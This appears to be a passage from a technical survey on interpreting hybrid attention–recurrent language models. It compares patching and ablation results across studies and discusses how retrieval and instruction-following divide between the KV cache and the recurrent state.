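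The closest transformer equivalent to replacing one layer's state in Mamba is replacing the keys and values of all earlier tokens in one layer. The state of one layer in Mamba-130M contains 24,576 numbers, while one attention head in Pythia-160M outputs 64 at each position. Finding that one layer's state carries a behaviour in Mamba therefore localises the behaviour much less precisely than finding that one head carries it in a transformer.

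| Intervention in Mamba | Closest equivalent in a transformer | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the residual stream at one position | the same intervention | the models' layers differ in size and number |
| Replace a layer's state | replace that layer's keys and values for all earlier tokens | the state has already merged the tokens |
| Replace the recurrence's input at one position | replace the key and value at one position | the input blends up to four tokens |
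| Set one implicit attention weight to zero | block attention between two positions | the token still erases, and the other weights don't grow to compensate |
| Replace the step size at one position | none | it changes both what the token writes and how much of the past survives |

A state patch can be more precise if the two texts differ in only one token. Suppose one text contains the pairs "A 2 C 3" and the other "A 2 C 8", and an experimenter moves the state from the second run into the first. If the model then answers 8 when asked about C, the effect must come from the changed value, because nothing else differs. If the second text were "B 5 C 8", the patch would also replace the other pair, and a changed answer would be harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues changed only one token at a time, so their state patches identify the information that matters. They then found the position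 it came from by replacing the recurrence's inputs one by one, which is much closer to patching a single key and value in a transformer.

Residual-stream patching is the most comparable intervention, and it supports the finding that both Mamba and Pythia depend on the subject's last token before the end of the prompt. None of these studies made a fair comparison of states, which would use the same pairs of texts in both models and replace all of a transformer layer's earlier keys and values wherever it replaces a Mamba layer's state.

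## Hybrid models, where attention and recurrence share size and training data

Within a single hybrid model, differences between attention and recurrent layers can't come from model size, training data or seed, because the layers share all three. The comparison is still imperfect, because most hybrids have several times as many recurrent layers as attention layers.

The drawback is that layers trained together may divide the work. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) found evidence of this in SWAX, a hybrid of sliding-window attention and xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM. Larger attention windows made SWAX worse on long contexts. According to the paper, a short window forces the recurrent layers to learn long-term storage because attention can't reach that far back.

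The division can be even more uneven in hybrids made by converting a trained transformer. These models typically use a weighted sum of the outputs of sliding-window attention and linear attention (*Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, 2025). *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) cites a finding by Benfeghoul and colleagues that such models often bypass linear attention. Models trained as hybrids from the start are a better test of what each kind of layer learns.

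### Removing the attention heads

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested whether retrieval in hybrids depends only on attention. They used RecurrentGemma-2B and 9B, which have about two recurrent layers per attention layer and a 2,048-token attention window, and Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has full attention in one of every eight layers. Each model had to find one sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park among essays of up to 4,096 tokens.

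They ranked the heads by the entropy of their attention weights:

$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log_2 a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the weight on token $t$. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10. Michalak and Abreu kept the $k$ heads with the lowest entropy and set the outputs of the others to zero, usually only while the model was writing its answer.

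With no attention heads left, all three models scored 0% on retrieval. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, which can help purely recurrent models, did not restore it. But Michalak and Abreu report near-perfect retrieval with about 15% of the heads, or five of the 32 in each of Jamba's attention layers.

They also measured Jamba's general language ability, using MMLU and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks:

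| Heads kept per attention layer | Change on GLUE | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 32 | −9.1 points | −6 points |
| None | −6.6 points | about −42 points |

Removing every head hurt GLUE slightly less than removing most of them, possibly because the ranking by entropy kept some of the wrong heads. The large fall on MMLU doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost knowledge, because Bick and colleagues found that MMLU depends on a few heads that pick out the right option. Michalak and Abreu say that the model with five heads kept 84% of its MMLU performance. This is inconsistent with a six-point drop, because the two figures together imply an original score of about 38, which is too low to fall by 42 points.

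The results are good evidence that these models need attention for retrieval, but another experiment by Michalak and Abreu suggests that other layers contribute too. They switched off all attention in RecurrentGemma-2B while it read the prompt, then switched it back on while it wrote. The model scored 68.8%, compared with 50.3% when unmodified. It is unclear why the score rose, but the keys and values that attention later read must have been computed with only the recurrent and feed-forward layers working. When they instead hid the needle from attention while the model wrote, the score fell to 3.7%.

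Michalak and Abreu acknowledge that removing attention heads also changes the input to every later layer, including the recurrent ones. Some of the failure when no heads remain could come from recurrent layers receiving activations unlike any in training.

### What each memory carries forward

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, left all the layers working and intervened on the models' memories. They split each prompt into a context and a query. After the model had read the context, they kept either the KV cache or the recurrent state, emptied the other, and let the model process the query normally. The main models were Qwen3.5-4B, which alternates Gated DeltaNet and attention layers, and Falcon-H1-3B, which runs Mamba and attention side by side in every layer. The table gives scores from 0 to 1:

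| Task | Qwen: both | Qwen: state only | Qwen: cache only | Falcon: both | Falcon: state only | Falcon: cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a key in a dictionary | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Give the item at a position in a list | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Answer in the requested language | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Answer in character, e.g. as a pirate | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

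Exact retrieval failed without the cache, and the instruction to answer in a particular language had almost no effect without the recurrent state. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language 90% of the time but almost never answered in it.

The result for retrieval held in all nine hybrids tested, where scores with the state alone never exceeded 0.02. The style result was less general, since in the two larger Falcon models the cache alone preserved the character better than the state alone did.

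Emptying one memory creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, so Afendulev and colleagues also swapped memories between two complete contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction. When the cache came from one context and the state from the other, both main models took the value from the cache's context and the language from the state's context at least 99% of the time. When both memories came from the same context, the models answered correctly almost every time. Neither memory was empty in this test, so the unnatural combination created by emptying one can't explain the result.

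Another control checks that restoring a recurrent state changes the model's output logits. Many implementations silently ignore the restored state when the query arrives as one block of tokens. The model then runs without any context, and its failure looks like proof that the state contains nothing useful. In one model, restoring the state did not change the logits at all until this software error was fixed, after which the largest change was 12.1. Any study that reports zero retrieval from a recurrent state needs this check.

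The state does retain a rough record of the words it has processed. Afendulev and colleagues gave the models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether "sleep" had appeared. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes for 87% of related words but 10% of unrelated ones. With only the cache, it never made this mistake. LSTMs in Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments also retained the topic of distant text but not its exact wording.

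Purely recurrent models can recall at least some key-value pairs, so scores of zero suggest that hybrids rely on attention for this recall. Confirming that the presence of attention caused the difference would require a comparison with a purely recurrent model of the same size and training.

### Linear attention builds the query

A lookup needs a query as well as stored entries. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that linear-attention layers build much of this query. They studied Qwen3.5 models and Granite-4.0-H, which uses Mamba-2. Each prompt had eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", followed by a question about one key and the start of a reply, "The value of mango is".

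When they cut Qwen3.5-9B off after successive layers, retrieval accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer they call the reader. They then intervened on each group of three linear-attention layers in two ways. Removal set the group's output to zero at every position. Transplantation replaced the group's output at the final position with its output from a prompt with the same dictionary but a different query key.

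Removing the group just before the reader left accuracy at 100%, although the reader's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Transplanting that group's output, however, made the model answer the other prompt's question in 99% of cases, while transplanting any other group's output never did. Later attention layers evidently use this group's output when it is present but can recover the answer without it.

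Zeng and colleagues also recomputed the reader's attention with either its query or its keys taken from a run without this group. The correct entry's advantage in log attention fell from 5.45 to 1.36 with the altered query, but only to 4.80 with the altered keys. Replacing the group's recurrent state just before the final token with the state from another prompt redirected 99% of answers. Replacing only the group's input at the final token redirected none, so the state carries the name of the requested key.

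The group's importance under removal varied widely with model size, even where transplantation kept working:

| Model | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (several groups together) | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (several groups together) | 34% | 75% |

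Different recurrent designs can do this job. Zeng and colleagues replaced the group in a 1-billion-parameter Granite model with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they removed the group without replacing it. A linear map alone gave 24%, and the Qwen layers with their recurrence switched off gave 28%, so the translation can't explain the 92% accuracy. Transfer from the larger Granite model to Qwen3.5-9B worked much less well, with 46% accuracy compared with 35% after removal.

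This is consistent with the scores of zero for the recurrent state. Afendulev and colleagues emptied or kept the state before the question, so the recurrent layers could still read the question and build a query from it, whereas Zeng and colleagues changed the state after the question. The distance also differs, because the key in the mango prompt appears only a few tokens before the answer and the recurrent state doesn't have to carry it far. The experiment shows that recurrence helps direct attention's lookup, but not that recurrence can store distant facts.

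### Passing on a name that the question leaves out

Kale and colleagues traced a harder case, their puzzle about Alice and the ball, in which the model has to work out the key itself. They copied the activation at the final position from one story into another, arranged so that each possible content of the activation would favour a different place:

| What the copied activation contains | Place it favours in the second story |
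|---|---|
| the first story's finished answer | office |
| the name Alice | garden |
| the row where the first story gave Alice's location | kitchen |
| none of these | hall |

The measured effect of the name is the rise in the logit for "garden" minus the rise in the logit for "hall". Subtracting the rise for "hall" removes any change that affects the logits of all places equally.

Nemotron-H-8B has 52 layers. The name's effect was largest at the input to layer 40, the last attention layer, and was gone by that layer's output. The model's four attention layers accounted for 95% of the rise in the finished answer, although 24 other layers also mix information between positions.

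The recurrent layers helped carry the name to that point. In four hybrids, Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with outputs from a story whose key was Bob. The lookup moved partly from Alice's place to Bob's. Outputs from a story with the same key but a different answer did not move it. Replacing the outputs of other recurrent layers, chosen because they contributed little, also produced some lookup for Bob but left Alice's nearly intact. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the selected layers are needed to find Alice than that they alone supply Bob.

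Eight heads in the attention layer accounted for most of the effect in Nemotron-H and in Nemotron-3-Nano, while in Granite-H the effect was spread over more heads. Holding all of the layer's heads at their original outputs eliminated the effect in Nemotron-H and Granite-H, but more than a third of it remained in Nemotron-3-Nano, which has another attention layer later in the network.

Recurrent layers after the last attention layer also do some retrieval. Kale and colleagues replaced the memories in these layers with ones in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of Alice's new place by 1.3 to 2.7. The factor was 2.7 in Nemotron-H, compared with only 1.06 when the swapped places were irrelevant to the question. Swapping Alice and Bob seldom changed the model's first choice, because the last attention layer had already put its own answer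 well ahead.

RecurrentGemma-9B, one of the models Michalak and Abreu used, was among the three hybrids that showed no such effect. Its recurrent state has no matrix of key-value associations to query. The other two, Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, do have such a matrix, so architecture alone does not explain which hybrids show the effect. Michalak and Abreu's conclusion may be right for RecurrentGemma but too strong for hybrids in general.

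### Necessity is not exclusivity

Removing all attention abolished retrieval in Michalak and Abreu's models. In Zeng and colleagues' models, removing only the first linear-attention layer cut retrieval to 5% or less, even though every attention layer was intact. Retrieval can therefore collapse when a component is removed even if that component does only part of the job. It behaves like the AND model from the discussion of perturbation scores, failing if either the query or the lookup is missing.

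Removal can also miss a component that matters. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the groups that direct the lookup didn't change accuracy, but transplanting their outputs redirected 98% of answers. The model has a backup for these groups, as the OR model does. Transplantation detects their effect because it tests whether a component's content affects the answer in the working model, while removal tests only whether the rest of the network can compensate.

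A model may need a recurrent layer for reasons unrelated to its recurrence. Zeng and colleagues replaced the first group of recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-9B with a linear map that processes each token separately. Retrieval remained perfect, although perplexity rose from 10.6 to 44.7. For retrieval, the group only needed to pass on each token's identity in a form that later layers could use.

Borobia and colleagues show why removal experiments also need to control for the number of layers removed. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing all 18 linear-attention layers lowered the average score on five benchmarks to 0.202, and removing 18 random layers lowered it to 0.199. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the drop came from losing linear attention or from losing three-quarters of the network.

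Perplexity showed a clearer difference in Falcon-H1-0.5B, where every layer has both a Mamba-2 path and an attention path. Removing all the Mamba-2 paths raised perplexity from 5.6 to 295, while removing all the attention paths raised it only to 17.7. In Qwen, perplexity was 268,337 after removing the 18 recurrent layers and 625 after removing the six attention layers. That comparison is less fair because the number of layers differed and their feed-forward networks were removed too. The Falcon result suggests that ordinary next-token prediction depends more on recurrence than on attention in that model.

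A layer's position can matter more than its type. Borobia and colleagues removed six random layers from Qwen in each of five trials. Perplexity averaged 350 in four of the trials, but the fifth, which removed the first layer among others, raised the overall average to 41,154. In the hybrids that Lee, Yu and colleagues trained from scratch, removing the first block, which contained both Mamba and attention, cut recall by up to 90%. Whichever of the two came first was more important when they ran in sequence, and the layer that merged their outputs mattered most when they ran in parallel.

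### Training can change the division

The division of work also depends on how developers train the model. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, blocked one route at a time between a long text and a question about it, then repeated the test after fine-tuning. The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on six question-answering datasets, whose texts averaged 84,000 tokens:

| | Both routes | Attention only | Recurrence only |
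|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.2% | 20.2% | 5.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 34.6% | 25.0% | 5.0% |

Attention supplied most of the accuracy, and fine-tuning improved only attention's contribution. But the model still lost a third of its original accuracy when recurrence could not carry information from the text. Attention alone preserved 63% of the model's accuracy on questions whose answers appeared word for word in the text, and 46% on questions whose answers did not.

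Lee, Singh and colleagues then added a training objective that hides the earlier text from attention, so the model has to use its recurrent state. This raised overall accuracy by 3.9 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 5.2 for Nemotron-H-4B, compared with ordinary fine-tuning using the same amount of compute. Accuracy through recurrence alone also improved substantially. The recurrent layers could therefore have carried more information than they did, and their weak results were partly due to how they were trained.

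However, reducing recurrent memory can sometimes help. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) restricted the linear-attention layers to a sliding window of recent tokens while attention kept access to the whole text, which clearly improved hybrids on texts longer than those in training. The window keeps the accumulated decay within the range the layers learned, much as LongMamba does by skipping tokens.

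### What attention maps would leave out

An attribution that covers only the attention layers would only partly explain these models. In the mango example, the reader's attention map would highlight the entry "mango=wood". It would not show why the reader attended to that entry, because the word "mango" near the end of the prompt affects the reader's query through recurrent layers. In an instruction such as "Answer only in French", attention may retrieve the word "French" without making the model write in French, so a high attention weight on "French" could reflect that retrieval rather than the word's effect on the output language.

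Adding the recurrent layers' implicit attention would help, but the result would also depend on the attribution rule for the attention layers. Under LRP rules that treat attention weights as constants, the requested key would get no credit for directing the lookup, even if the method covered every recurrent layer. Under AttnLRP it could get some, because the query receives a share of the relevance, which the recurrent layers' rules can trace back to earlier tokens. Changing "mango" to another key and measuring the effect on the answer would show how the answer depends on the key without relying on either set of rules.
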